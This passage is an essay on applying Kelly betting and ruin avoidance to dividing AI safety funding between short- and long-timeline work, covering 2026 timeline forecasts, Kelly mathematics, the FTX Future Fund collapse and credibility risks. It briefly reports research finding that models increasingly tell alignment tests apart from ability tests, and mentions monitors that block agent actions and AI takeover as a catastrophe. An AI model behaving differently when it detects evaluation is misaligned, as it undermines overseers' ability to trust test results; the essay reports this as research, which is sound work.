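# Ruin avoidance as a rule for dividing AI safety work between short and long timelines

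## The choice between short-timeline and long-timeline safety work

AI safety work aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether because an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended or because people misuse it. Foundations, governments and AI companies fund it. Much of this work has to produce results before transformative AI arrives, and nobody knows when that will be. Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of science or by being able to take over from humanity if its aims were misaligned with human ones.

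Some safety projects help only if advanced AI arrives within a few years, while others need a decade before they help. Money and people are scarce, so funders must decide how much goes to each. Gamblers also divide limited money among uncertain outcomes, and they have rules for doing so without going broke. Those rules might carry over to AI safety, or funders might do better by aiming for the best expected result.

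### Timelines as a distribution

A person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over the date when transformative AI arrives. People usually summarize the distribution by its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Sometimes they add an 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance of arrival before it and a 10% chance of arrival after it.

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord explained why the compression misleads. He divided by US presidential term the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The forecast was for AI that can match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Kokotajlo put 28% on the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. His most likely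 year was 2028, yet he saw only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Ord's own distribution for the arrival of AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress has a similar shape but extends further. Its median is 2038 and its 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. He thinks everyone's distribution should look roughly like this, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range, and because most of those people hold wide distributions. Some of the disagreement between the camps may be only apparent, since someone who stresses that AI could transform the world in a few years and someone who stresses that ten or twenty years is more likely could hold the same distribution.

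Ord divides the possible arrival dates of transformative AI by presidential term. Such non-overlapping periods, or arrival windows, also show how different the world in which safety work has to succeed could be. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the president, the leading companies and the main techniques will probably be those of today. By 2035, Ord notes, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, China may be ahead in chips, and mass unemployment may have changed what regulation voters will accept. He thinks it would be a mistake to plan only for the most likely term, because that gives up the chance to hedge against early arrival and to use the extra time if arrival is late.

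### The forecasts of autumn 2026

Kokotajlo revised his figures within the year. He belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that updates its estimates roughly every quarter. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

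Forecasts then moved sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to the world's best human research team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Ord's essay uses a similar milestone, and Kokotajlo's distribution there put 28% on a period ending a year later.

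METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had given it extensive access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a probability of less than 4% to a figure that high by November. A straight-line projection of the recent pace reaches the superhuman researcher by the end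 of 2027, even without further help from automation. When they kept only runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date fell to February 2027, because in the model faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. There is also a more ordinary possible explanation for the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models had similarly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. If Anthropic made the same one-time jump later, progress may well stay fast, but there is less reason to expect it to keep getting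 faster.

A second piece of evidence appeared after the November 10 forecast, so it cannot have caused the forecast. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Two days later, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

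That ratio overstates any change in what AI can do. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on this measure despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the bend in the line is consistent with OpenAI catching up, since it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that and reads the data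 as further support for acceleration. The data do support acceleration, but they are weak evidence about timelines.

Other evidence from the same month is mixed. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Models were weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness could slow the feedback that the 2027 forecasts depend on.

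Some serious forecasters still expect much later dates. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters surveyed in April and May, gave a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasted this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which predicted "AGI 2027" (AGI being artificial general intelligence) without defining the term. The panel answered before the autumn's evidence came in, and similar groups have underestimated progress before. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. These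 are reasons to shift the panel's date earlier, but late dates still deserve some weight because the AI Futures Project itself leaves at least a 35% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will not exist before 2028.

### What the money can buy

A short-timeline bet is work that pays off mainly if transformative AI arrives within a few years. The standard example is safety work inside AI companies, such as testing the next model before release, monitoring it in use, and agreeing when to hold it back. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, is also a short-timeline bet. Companies would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given milestone. Outside the companies, METR's *Notes* page lists several short-timeline projects from 2026. In one, Reilly Haskins and colleagues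 examined a monitor that can block individual actions by an AI agent, and set out what would have to be true for it to work. In another, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor found that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because the test environment looks fake. Such results are most valuable while the models and methods studied are still in use.

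Long-timeline work is useful mainly if advanced AI arrives later. Ord's examples are founding a research field, building an organisation or a movement, foundational research, writing a book, completing a PhD and training promising students. Most of these would achieve less than quicker options if only the next three years counted, but their effects can compound. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of AI governance. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to hire them. Giving What We Can, which Ord and Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income, has since attracted more than 10,000 members.

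Some work helps on any timeline. Independent measurement of what AI can do will be useful both next year and in 2040, and it reduces uncertainty about timelines. Laws that set duties for the developers of the most advanced AI, such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, can also help early and keep helping if legislators update them. Work aimed at one timeline can also help on the other. Engineers who build a monitoring tool for the models of 2027 may learn something they still use ten years later, and a student who begins training now may be doing useful work within two years.

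### Expected value and diminishing returns

The usual way to compare such options is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Ord applies it to writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years to have real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If the book is worth 100 points when it comes out in time and nothing when it comes too late, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 points. A reader who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast would give the book a much lower value. If AI that can do all white-collar work makes the book too late, a 35% chance of its arrival before 2028 leaves at most 65 points, and a 65% chance leaves at most 35. The comparison also depends on how much a unit of effort achieves, which may vary with when transformative AI arrives.

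Diminishing returns mean that each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before, usually because people take the best opportunities first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $3 million and measures results in points of expected preparedness, meaning how ready the world will be when transformative AI arrives, averaged over possible arrival dates according to their probability. The first million for monitoring tools adds 10 points, the second 6 and the third 3. The first million for training students adds 8 points, the second 5 and the third 2. Each million for monitoring adds more than the corresponding million for students, yet spending all the money on monitoring yields 19 points, while spending two million on monitoring and one on students yields 24. This funder spreads the money across early and late dates because doing so achieves more, not out of fear of ruin.

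### The proposal

The gambler's approach also requires the funder to treat the money, staff time and goodwill available for AI safety as a bankroll, the total from which a gambler draws every stake. The funder must never stake all of it on one arrival date for advanced AI, however persuasive the forecast, and must size each bet to keep the chance of ruin low. Ruin means an unrecoverable loss of money, of standing with governments and the public, or of civilisation itself. The proposal sizes the bets with the Kelly rule, a formula for the share of a bankroll to stake. Its more cautious form stakes only a fixed fraction of that share.

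Much of the rule's appeal is that it guards against the damage a single large bet can do. A gambler who stakes everything on each favourable bet maximises expected winnings every time but is penniless after the first loss. A safety community that spent everything on preparing for 2027 could find itself in 2035 with no money and little credibility. Ord already expects some people to treat those who wrote the 2027 scenario as discredited if transformative AI doesn't arrive that year. If the community instead put everything into students and theory, transformative AI could arrive in 2028, before the students had finished their training. Forecasters who follow the evidence closely disagree by decades, and some of them changed their minds sharply between August and November. A rule that reserves some resources for every possible arrival date lets a funder act before that disagreement is settled.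 The Kelly formula also gives a specific figure for how much to stake, which the general advice to diversify does not.

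## Kelly betting, fractional Kelly and the probability of ruin

The Kelly figure comes from a simple game in which a gambler can bet any part of their bankroll on a coin that lands in their favour with probability p. The gambler knows that p is above one half and can play as many rounds as they like. Each bet pays even money, so a win adds the stake to the bankroll and a loss subtracts it.

Staking everything each time gives the highest expected winnings, since at p = 0.6 each dollar staked gains 20 cents on average. Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, point out that this holds however small the edge. But a gambler who stakes everything at p = 0.6 has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten rounds. Betting as little as possible minimises the chance of going broke, but it also minimises the expected gain, as Thorp (2006) observes in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting,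 and the Stock Market*. Thorp, the mathematician who worked out card counting at blackjack, used Kelly's rule to size his bets there and later in a hedge fund.

### The stake that grows fastest

The rule itself is from Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. John Kelly worked on communication theory at Bell Labs, and his gambler receives tips about baseball games over an unreliable private wire. Suppose this gambler stakes the same fraction f of the bankroll in every round. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, the bankroll is its starting size times

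(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, W log(1 + f) + L log(1 − f). Over many rounds the share of wins settles at p, so the average growth of the logarithm per round settles at

g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The Kelly stake is the f that maximizes g. The slope of g is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f). Multiplying out gives f = 2p − 1. The slope falls as f rises, so this is the maximum.

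At p = 0.6 the Kelly stake is therefore 20% of the bankroll. The growth rate is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8, or about 0.020 with natural logarithms. At that rate a bankroll doubles roughly every 34 rounds. The expected bankroll rises faster, by 4% a round, because a few very lucky runs pull up the average.

Staking more than this makes the bankroll grow more slowly. A gambler who stakes 30% a round gets about the same growth as one who stakes 10%. Growth stops at about 39%, and at 50% the typical bankroll shrinks by more than 3% a round. Each bet is still favourable at 50%, but a gambler who keeps staking that much will see the bankroll dwindle towards zero with probability 1.

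For a bet that pays b dollars per dollar staked, the same calculation gives f = (bp − (1 − p))/b, the expected gain per dollar divided by the odds. Long shots therefore get small stakes even when they are very good bets. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes unpopular lottery numbers that return, on average, 82.7% more than they cost. Most of that advantage comes from prizes the player will almost never win, so the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million is only 65 one-dollar tickets.

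### What the theorems prove

Kelly proved that in an endless game his gambler will, with probability 1, eventually get ahead of any gambler who stakes a different fixed fraction and then stay ahead. Five years later the statistician Breiman showed that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is best in the long run, both for the size of the fortune after a given number of rounds and for the number of rounds it takes to reach a given fortune. His results also cover rivals who vary their fraction as they go. Ziemba and MacLean, in *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, state the first of Breiman's results precisely: if a rival's strategy differs enough that its expected logarithm falls further and further behind, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's grows without limit.

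The result about speed holds only for distant goals. In Thorp's approximation, the expected number of rounds needed to multiply the bankroll by C is log C divided by g(f). With the 60% coin, a hundredfold increase takes about 229 rounds at the Kelly stake and 306 at half of it. For a nearby goal, the fastest strategy can be quite different, and it is complicated even in this simple game. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) disproved Breiman's conjecture that the fastest gambler would make Kelly bets until the bankroll passed a threshold and then try to reach the target in a single round. Deadlines matter even more. Thorp imagines a gambler with $1 who needs $1,024 after ten rounds. The gambler can succeed only by staking everything in every round, so Kelly betting is certain to fail.

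Kelly betting can also take a very long time to show its advantage. Thorp compares a Kelly bettor, who stakes 2% on a coin with a 51% chance of winning, with a half-Kelly bettor, who stakes 1%. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor's expected lead is only half a standard deviation, so the chance of being ahead is roughly 69%. Raising that chance to 98% takes 160,000 tosses. A larger edge shortens the wait. With the 60% coin, the same formula gives the Kelly bettor an 84% chance of being ahead after about 390 rounds. Very few grantmakers will make that many comparable decisions.

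### Betting less than Kelly

A gambler who never stakes the whole bankroll can't lose all of it if money is infinitely divisible, but can still lose nearly all of it. Ziemba reports a simulation in which gamblers started with $1,000 and made 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% on the amount staked. Over 1,000 runs, the median Kelly bettor finished with $17,269, and 166 finished with more than a hundred times their starting money. But 130 failed to finish ahead, and the unluckiest finished with $18. In a more extreme example from Hsieh and Barmish, a coin has a 99% chance of winning, and the Kelly stake is 98% of the bankroll. Over 252 bets, the gambler has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and each loss takes 98% of the bankroll.

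Most users therefore stake only a fixed fraction c of the Kelly amount. In Ziemba's simulation, half-Kelly bettors finished with a median of $8,043, less than half the full-Kelly figure. But only 46 of them failed to finish ahead, and the worst outcome was $145.

Thorp derives the general trade-off by replacing the coin with a stream of very small bets. If the average return on a dollar staked is m and its variance is s², the growth rate at stake f is mf − s²f²/2, which peaks at the Kelly stake, f = m/s². Betting c times the Kelly stake gives a growth rate of (m²/s²)(c − c²/2). Dividing this by its value at c = 1 shows that a fractional bettor keeps a share c(2 − c) of the maximum growth rate.

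The same model gives the chance of a large loss. The logarithm of the bankroll grows at an average rate g, with variance s²f² per unit of time. The chance that the bankroll ever falls to a share x of its starting value is x raised to the power 2g/(s²f²). For someone betting a fraction c of the Kelly stake, this becomes x^(2/c − 1). At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever being down to half the starting money is 1/2, and the chance of being down to a tenth is 1/10. At half Kelly, which keeps 75% of the full Kelly growth rate, the exponent is 3, and those chances fall to 1/8 and 1/1,000.

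| Share of the Kelly stake | Stake on the 60% coin | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever halving | Chance of doubling before halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 5% | 44% | 1 in 128 | 99% |
| 1/2 | 10% | 75% | 1 in 8 | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 1 in 2 | 67% |
| 3/2 | 30% | 75% | 79% | 56% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | certain | 50% |

No bettor should want the stakes in the last two rows, since a smaller stake gives at least as much growth with less danger. The choice among the smaller stakes depends on how much growth the bettor will give up for safety. In Thorp's experience, most people strongly prefer half Kelly or something near it. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes an even more cautious criterion, maximising average log growth divided by its standard deviation, which on the 60% coin means not betting at all.

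Mistakes about the odds are another reason to stake less. Suppose a gambler believes p is 0.6 when it is really 0.55. The correct Kelly stake is 10%, so the 20% they bet is twice Kelly, and their long-run growth is very slightly negative. If they had bet half of what they thought was the Kelly stake, they would have bet exactly the right amount. Thorp used conservative estimates of his edge for this reason when he tested a sports betting system in 1994. The test started with a $50,000 bankroll and made a profit of $123,000 in 101 days. A bettor can also arrive at a fractional stake by moving their forecast part of the way towards the market's.

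The formulas in the table work best for many small gains and losses. They can fail badly when a rare loss is very large, so they are risky to apply to problems with catastrophic losses. Hsieh and Barmish consider a bet that gains 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it with probability 0.05. The usual approximation recommends staking 143% of the bankroll. A gambler who can't borrow and so stakes 100% will lose money over time, with a log growth rate of −0.017. The true Kelly stake is 67%, with a log growth rate of +0.040.

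### A bound on large losses

Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, found a limit on losses that doesn't need the small-bet approximation. Let R be the factor by which a round multiplies the bankroll, and pick a positive number λ. If the stakes satisfy

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1,

where E stands for the expected value, then the chance that the bankroll ever falls below a share α of its starting size is less than α^λ. The reason is fairly simple. Under this condition, the bankroll raised to the power −λ starts at 1 and has no upward drift. A fall below α would push it above α^(−λ), and a quantity that starts at 1, stays positive and doesn't drift upwards can do that with probability at most α^λ.

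A gambler can therefore choose the risk first and then work out the stake. Busseti and colleagues consider a gambler who accepts at most a 10% chance of ever losing more than 30% of the bankroll. Here α = 0.7 and α^λ = 0.1, so λ = log 0.1 / log 0.7, or about 6.46. The same λ also limits the chance of every other loss. For example, the chance of ever losing half the bankroll is at most 0.5^6.46, or about 0.011. On the 60% coin, this gambler could stake about 5.4% of the bankroll, a little over a quarter of the Kelly stake, and would get somewhat less than half the maximum growth.

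For a single bet with two outcomes, the constrained solution is always full Kelly or a fraction of it. With many simultaneous bets, it can do better than fractional Kelly because it changes the mix of bets as well as the total amount staked. Busseti and colleagues simulated a gambler with 19 risky bets and the option to hold cash. Full Kelly lost more than 30% of the starting money in about 40% of runs. When they adjusted fractional Kelly and the constrained bets to bring that risk down to about 10%, fractional Kelly grew at around 0.035 per round and the constrained bets at 0.047. In a second test, modelled on a financial portfolio, the two performed almost equally well. Fractional Kelly is thus a reasonable shortcut, though it sometimes gives up a good deal of growth.

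### What the chosen fraction says about preferences

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function, which assigns a number to how much a person values each level of wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed using the logarithm of wealth in 1738. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the wealth, and each doubling of wealth is worth the same as the last. Losing everything has a value of minus infinity, so a person with this utility will never accept a bet that could leave them with nothing.

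Relative risk aversion, usually written γ, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth rises. If that value is proportional to 1/w^γ at wealth w, then γ = 0 describes someone who cares only about expected money, and γ = 1 describes logarithmic utility. In the small-bet model, a person with risk aversion γ maximises mf − γs²f²/2 by staking f = m/(γs²), which is the Kelly stake divided by γ. The fraction of Kelly is therefore c = 1/γ, so half Kelly suits someone with γ = 2, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth half as much as the one before.

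Ziemba and MacLean note that the relation is exact when returns are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and approximate otherwise. It is nearly exact for the 60% coin, where a person with γ = 2 would stake 10.1% and half Kelly is 10%. The relation fails for an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai, which had an 80% chance of at least doubling his money, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing all of it. If the gain is counted as exactly double, the Kelly stake is 97.5% of wealth. Half of that is just under 49% (Ziemba and MacLean print 38.75%, apparently a slip), but someone with γ = 2 should stake about 80%. Pabrai invested 10%. Ziemba and MacLean think a stake far below 97.5% was sensible because he had other opportunities and might have misjudged the probabilities.

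### Repeated bets or logarithmic utility?

Kelly denied that his rule depended on any such preference. He wrote that his reason for using the logarithm had "nothing to do with the value function which [the gambler] attached to his money". He used it because logarithms add up over repeated bets, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Many defenders of the rule still explain it this way. Consider a stock that rises 50% or falls 40% each day with equal probability. It gains 5% a day on average, but one rise and one fall multiply an investment by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Someone who keeps all their money in the stock will almost certainly lose nearly everything eventually. Someone who keeps 10% in it, and restores that share every day, gains 0.8% from the same pair of days.

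The objection is that repetition doesn't change which strategy has the highest expected value. Take a double-or-nothing bet with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything multiplies the expected bankroll by 1.6 each round. The Kelly stake is 60% of the bankroll, which multiplies it by 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.36. When rounds are independent, these factors multiply, so after ten rounds each starting dollar has an expected value of about $110 for the gambler who stakes everything and $22 for the Kelly bettor. The $110 already allows for going broke, because it is the average of a 10.7% chance of $1,024 and an 89.3% chance of nothing. The Kelly bettor's median result is $6.87. A person who cared only about expected money would stake everything in every round.

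After any finite number of rounds, staking everything has the higher expected value, and every real game is finite. Some defenders reply that the all-in gambler is certain to go broke if the game never ends, which makes the strategy's expected value zero. That is true of the endless game, but the expected values of ever longer games needn't approach the expected value of an endless one.

A better defence of Kelly betting is that, over many rounds, it gives close to the best median outcome. The same holds for any other fixed percentile, such as the result that 90% of gamblers exceed. Most people would find that attractive, but maximising the median is a flawed principle for making decisions because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. Maximising every percentile at once would avoid this flaw, but it isn't possible in a finite game. In the 80% game, the best outcome goes to the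 gambler who stakes everything and wins every round, and a Kelly bettor gives up that outcome to do better in the others.

The economist Paul Samuelson, the Kelly rule's best-known critic, showed that a long series of bets doesn't make everyone behave like a Kelly bettor. Ziemba describes three investors whom Samuelson invented. All can hold cash or a stock that turns each dollar into either $4 or 25 cents with equal probability. Tom values wealth by its square root (γ = 1/2) and puts everything in the stock. Dick, the Kelly bettor, has logarithmic utility and puts in half. Harriet has γ = 2 and puts in two ninths. If returns are independent from one period to the next and the investors can rebalance each time, none of them changes this share as the horizon lengthens. Investing half, as Dick does, would be worse for Harriet by her own standards in every period, and repeating the bet wouldn't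 reduce the harm.

Ziemba, who has used Kelly betting at racetracks and in futures markets, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He also cites how Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, described the disagreement. Kelly is the best rule in the long run for people who value the rate of growth they achieved, but it is generally wrong for people who value their final wealth in the same way however long the game lasts, unless their utility is logarithmic. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, part of a school called ergodicity economics, makes a time-average argument that also leads to a formula mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithmic utility.

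Samuelson's argument is stronger for anyone who faces a limited number of decisions. The growth theorems are true and undisputed, but they describe how different bettors will fare in the long run, not which result a person should want. Kelly himself acknowledged this for a game that stops, writing that the answer then depends on the relative values of being broke and of possessing a fortune. Because repetition alone doesn't justify the rule, a funder who adopts it needs a reason to think that the good their resources do rises roughly with the logarithm of those resources, or a reason to care more about the typical result than the average one.

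### Six assumptions

Even a funder with logarithmic preferences can use the formula only if the decision resembles the game. The standard case for Kelly betting relies on six features of that game:

1. There are many rounds. Wins and losses come close to their expected proportions only over a long series. In a single round of a favourable even-money bet, anyone who stakes more than Kelly will finish ahead of the Kelly bettor whenever the bet wins, which is more than half the time. Logarithmic utility can justify a Kelly stake even on one bet, but the growth theorems can't.

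2. The gambler can save money, reinvest winnings and vary the stakes. Kelly called reinvestment and control over the amounts "essential requirements". He imagined a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest what he wins. That man should ignore the rule and put the whole dollar each week on the bet with the highest expected return.

3. Winnings come in the same currency as the stake. The bankroll compounds because dollars won in one round become dollars to bet in the next. A grant that produces a good safety technique may be a great success without returning any money to the funder.

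4. At least one bet is favourable. The formula recommends a positive stake only when the expected gain is above zero. As Busseti and colleagues prove, if every available bet loses or merely breaks even on average, both the Kelly rule and their more cautious version say to keep everything in cash. When several outcomes exclude one another, the rule can include an individually unfavourable bet, but only alongside favourable ones.

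5. The gambler knows the odds. Stakes come directly from p and the payoff, and an overestimate of the edge by a factor of two is enough to wipe out all growth at full Kelly. A card counter can calculate these numbers fairly well. Forecasts of transformative AI moved by a year or more between August and November 2026.

6. Not betting is safe. Cash keeps its value in the game, so a gambler who stays out can't be ruined, and every reduction in the stake reduces the danger. If a catastrophe can happen whether or not anyone bets, holding money back may leave the danger as it was or make it worse.

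## What ruin means here, and whether it deserves extra weight

A gambler who stops betting keeps whatever money is left, but holding back may not protect a funder of AI safety work, because money isn't the only thing at risk. The field could also lose its standing with governments and the public, and civilisation could suffer a catastrophe. Some of these losses are easier to recover from than others, and spending less prevents only some of them.

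### When a funder loses its money

The FTX Future Fund is the best-known funder of this kind to go broke. It belonged to the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised to give away his whole fortune, once estimated at more than $22 billion. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. The fund launched in February 2022 and had awarded $160 million by September 1.

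In November 2022 a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer accounts, and FTX collapsed. The fund's board resigned, saying that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. About $90 million of its promised grants will never reach recipients, according to an unnamed person cited in FA Magazine's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*. Howcroft (2023) reports in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* that researchers at top universities, including a Cambridge student who had dropped out, did not have the money they were expecting. Others were trying to return their grants before they could be ordered to.

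FTX could not recover. Bankman-Fried had bought 13.5% of Anthropic for $500 million in late 2021, and later funding rounds diluted his share. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for $1.34 billion to repay customers. At the price range proposed for Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, those shares would have been worth about $35 billion, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. FTX's customers had first claim on the company's assets, so the Future Fund could never have counted on that money. Still, a bettor who goes broke loses the later winnings as well as the stake, and here the shares would have been worth about 26 times their sale price.

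The bankruptcy was permanent for the donor but only a setback for the field as a whole, which lost much less. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had also pledged most of his fortune, and his foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for work on many of the same problems.

Giving more slowly would not have saved the Future Fund. The losses came from the exchange, where Bankman-Fried was illegally using customers' money to make bets, and any money the fund had not yet paid out was lost with the company. Grants already spent had at least bought some research. In *Why didn’t the FTX Foundation secure its bag*, commenters disagreed about whether a board independent of FTX's owners could have protected the foundation's money, and one thought a judge would almost certainly have frozen it. Holding money in reserve protects donors only if they keep it somewhere safe. Our World in Data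 protected itself by turning down the $7.5 million the fund had pledged, after its trustees looked into the donor.

### When a field loses its standing

The collapse also hurt the reputation of effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had received $13.9 million from the fund, had listed the loss of major donors and a major loss of reputation as risks in its British charity filings, and both happened in the same week. Moskovitz wrote that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or given him convenient excuses for it. Will MacAskill, who co-founded the movement and advised the fund, replied to such criticism that anyone who committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. Kahn noted that MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier warned against doing harm for a good cause, partly because the bad publicity would do the cause more damage.

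AI safety could lose standing, even without a scandal, if people in the field warn of early AI that doesn't arrive. In his essay for Forethought, Ord imagines a 2035 in which people who work on catastrophic risks have lost much of their influence because so many years have passed without the changes they described. He thinks naming a single date is especially dangerous, because an academic may mean the median of a wide distribution, but most listeners take it as the date after which they can complain that nothing has happened. He advises being less willing to say things that would look discredited if timelines turn out to be long.

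Credibility is more like a gambler's bankroll than grant money is. Suppose a minister trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 90% chance that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2027 while the other gives 50%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the minister multiplies the trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to what actually happened, then rescales the results to add up to one. If AI arrives by then, the bolder forecaster's share rises from 50% to 64%. If it doesn't, the share falls to about 17%. A forecaster who had said 100% would in that case fall to zero, and no later success could raise the share again. This is the same arithmetic as staking the whole bankroll, and a forecaster can avoid ruin by never claiming certainty.

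Real audiences are less orderly than this minister. They forget, and they also blame a whole community for one member's forecast, which is part of what worries Ord. Fields do recover from failed predictions, but it can take years. Funders withdrew from AI research in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, after grand promises failed, and both of these "winters" lasted years before the money came back. If AI safety lost its audience in 2028 and transformative AI arrived in 2031, a loss the field could eventually have repaired would in practice be permanent.

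Cutting grants does little to prevent this, because the field's credibility depends on what it claims in public. A funder can pay for monitoring tools that will be ready in 2027 without predicting that AI will transform the world that year.

### When civilisation suffers a catastrophe

Ruin of this third kind means only irreversible catastrophes. Human extinction is one, and a takeover by AI systems that no one can later dislodge is probably another. Lesser disasters may not count, because people may be able to rebuild after them.

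A Kelly bettor's risk grows with the stake, but a safety funder lowers the risk of catastrophe by spending more on work that helps. Suppose civilisation has an 80% chance of surviving the arrival of transformative AI if the funder spends nothing, and an 84% chance if it spends its whole budget on such work. A cautious funder who spent only half, and never used the rest, might get 82.5%, which leaves a 17.5% chance of catastrophe instead of 16%. Spending less makes ruin more likely because other people are building AI whether or not anyone pays for safety. The last of the six assumptions behind Kelly betting, that not betting is safe, therefore fails completely.

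Some projects make things worse. Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable, and a grant can help start a company that then joins the AI race. Spending less on such projects reduces the danger. But because they lower the chance of survival on average, a funder who maximised expected value would reject them too, without a separate rule about ruin.

### Minimising catastrophe and maximising expected survival

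In the simplest version of the problem, avoiding ruin and maximising expected value are the same aim for someone who cares about civilisation as a whole.

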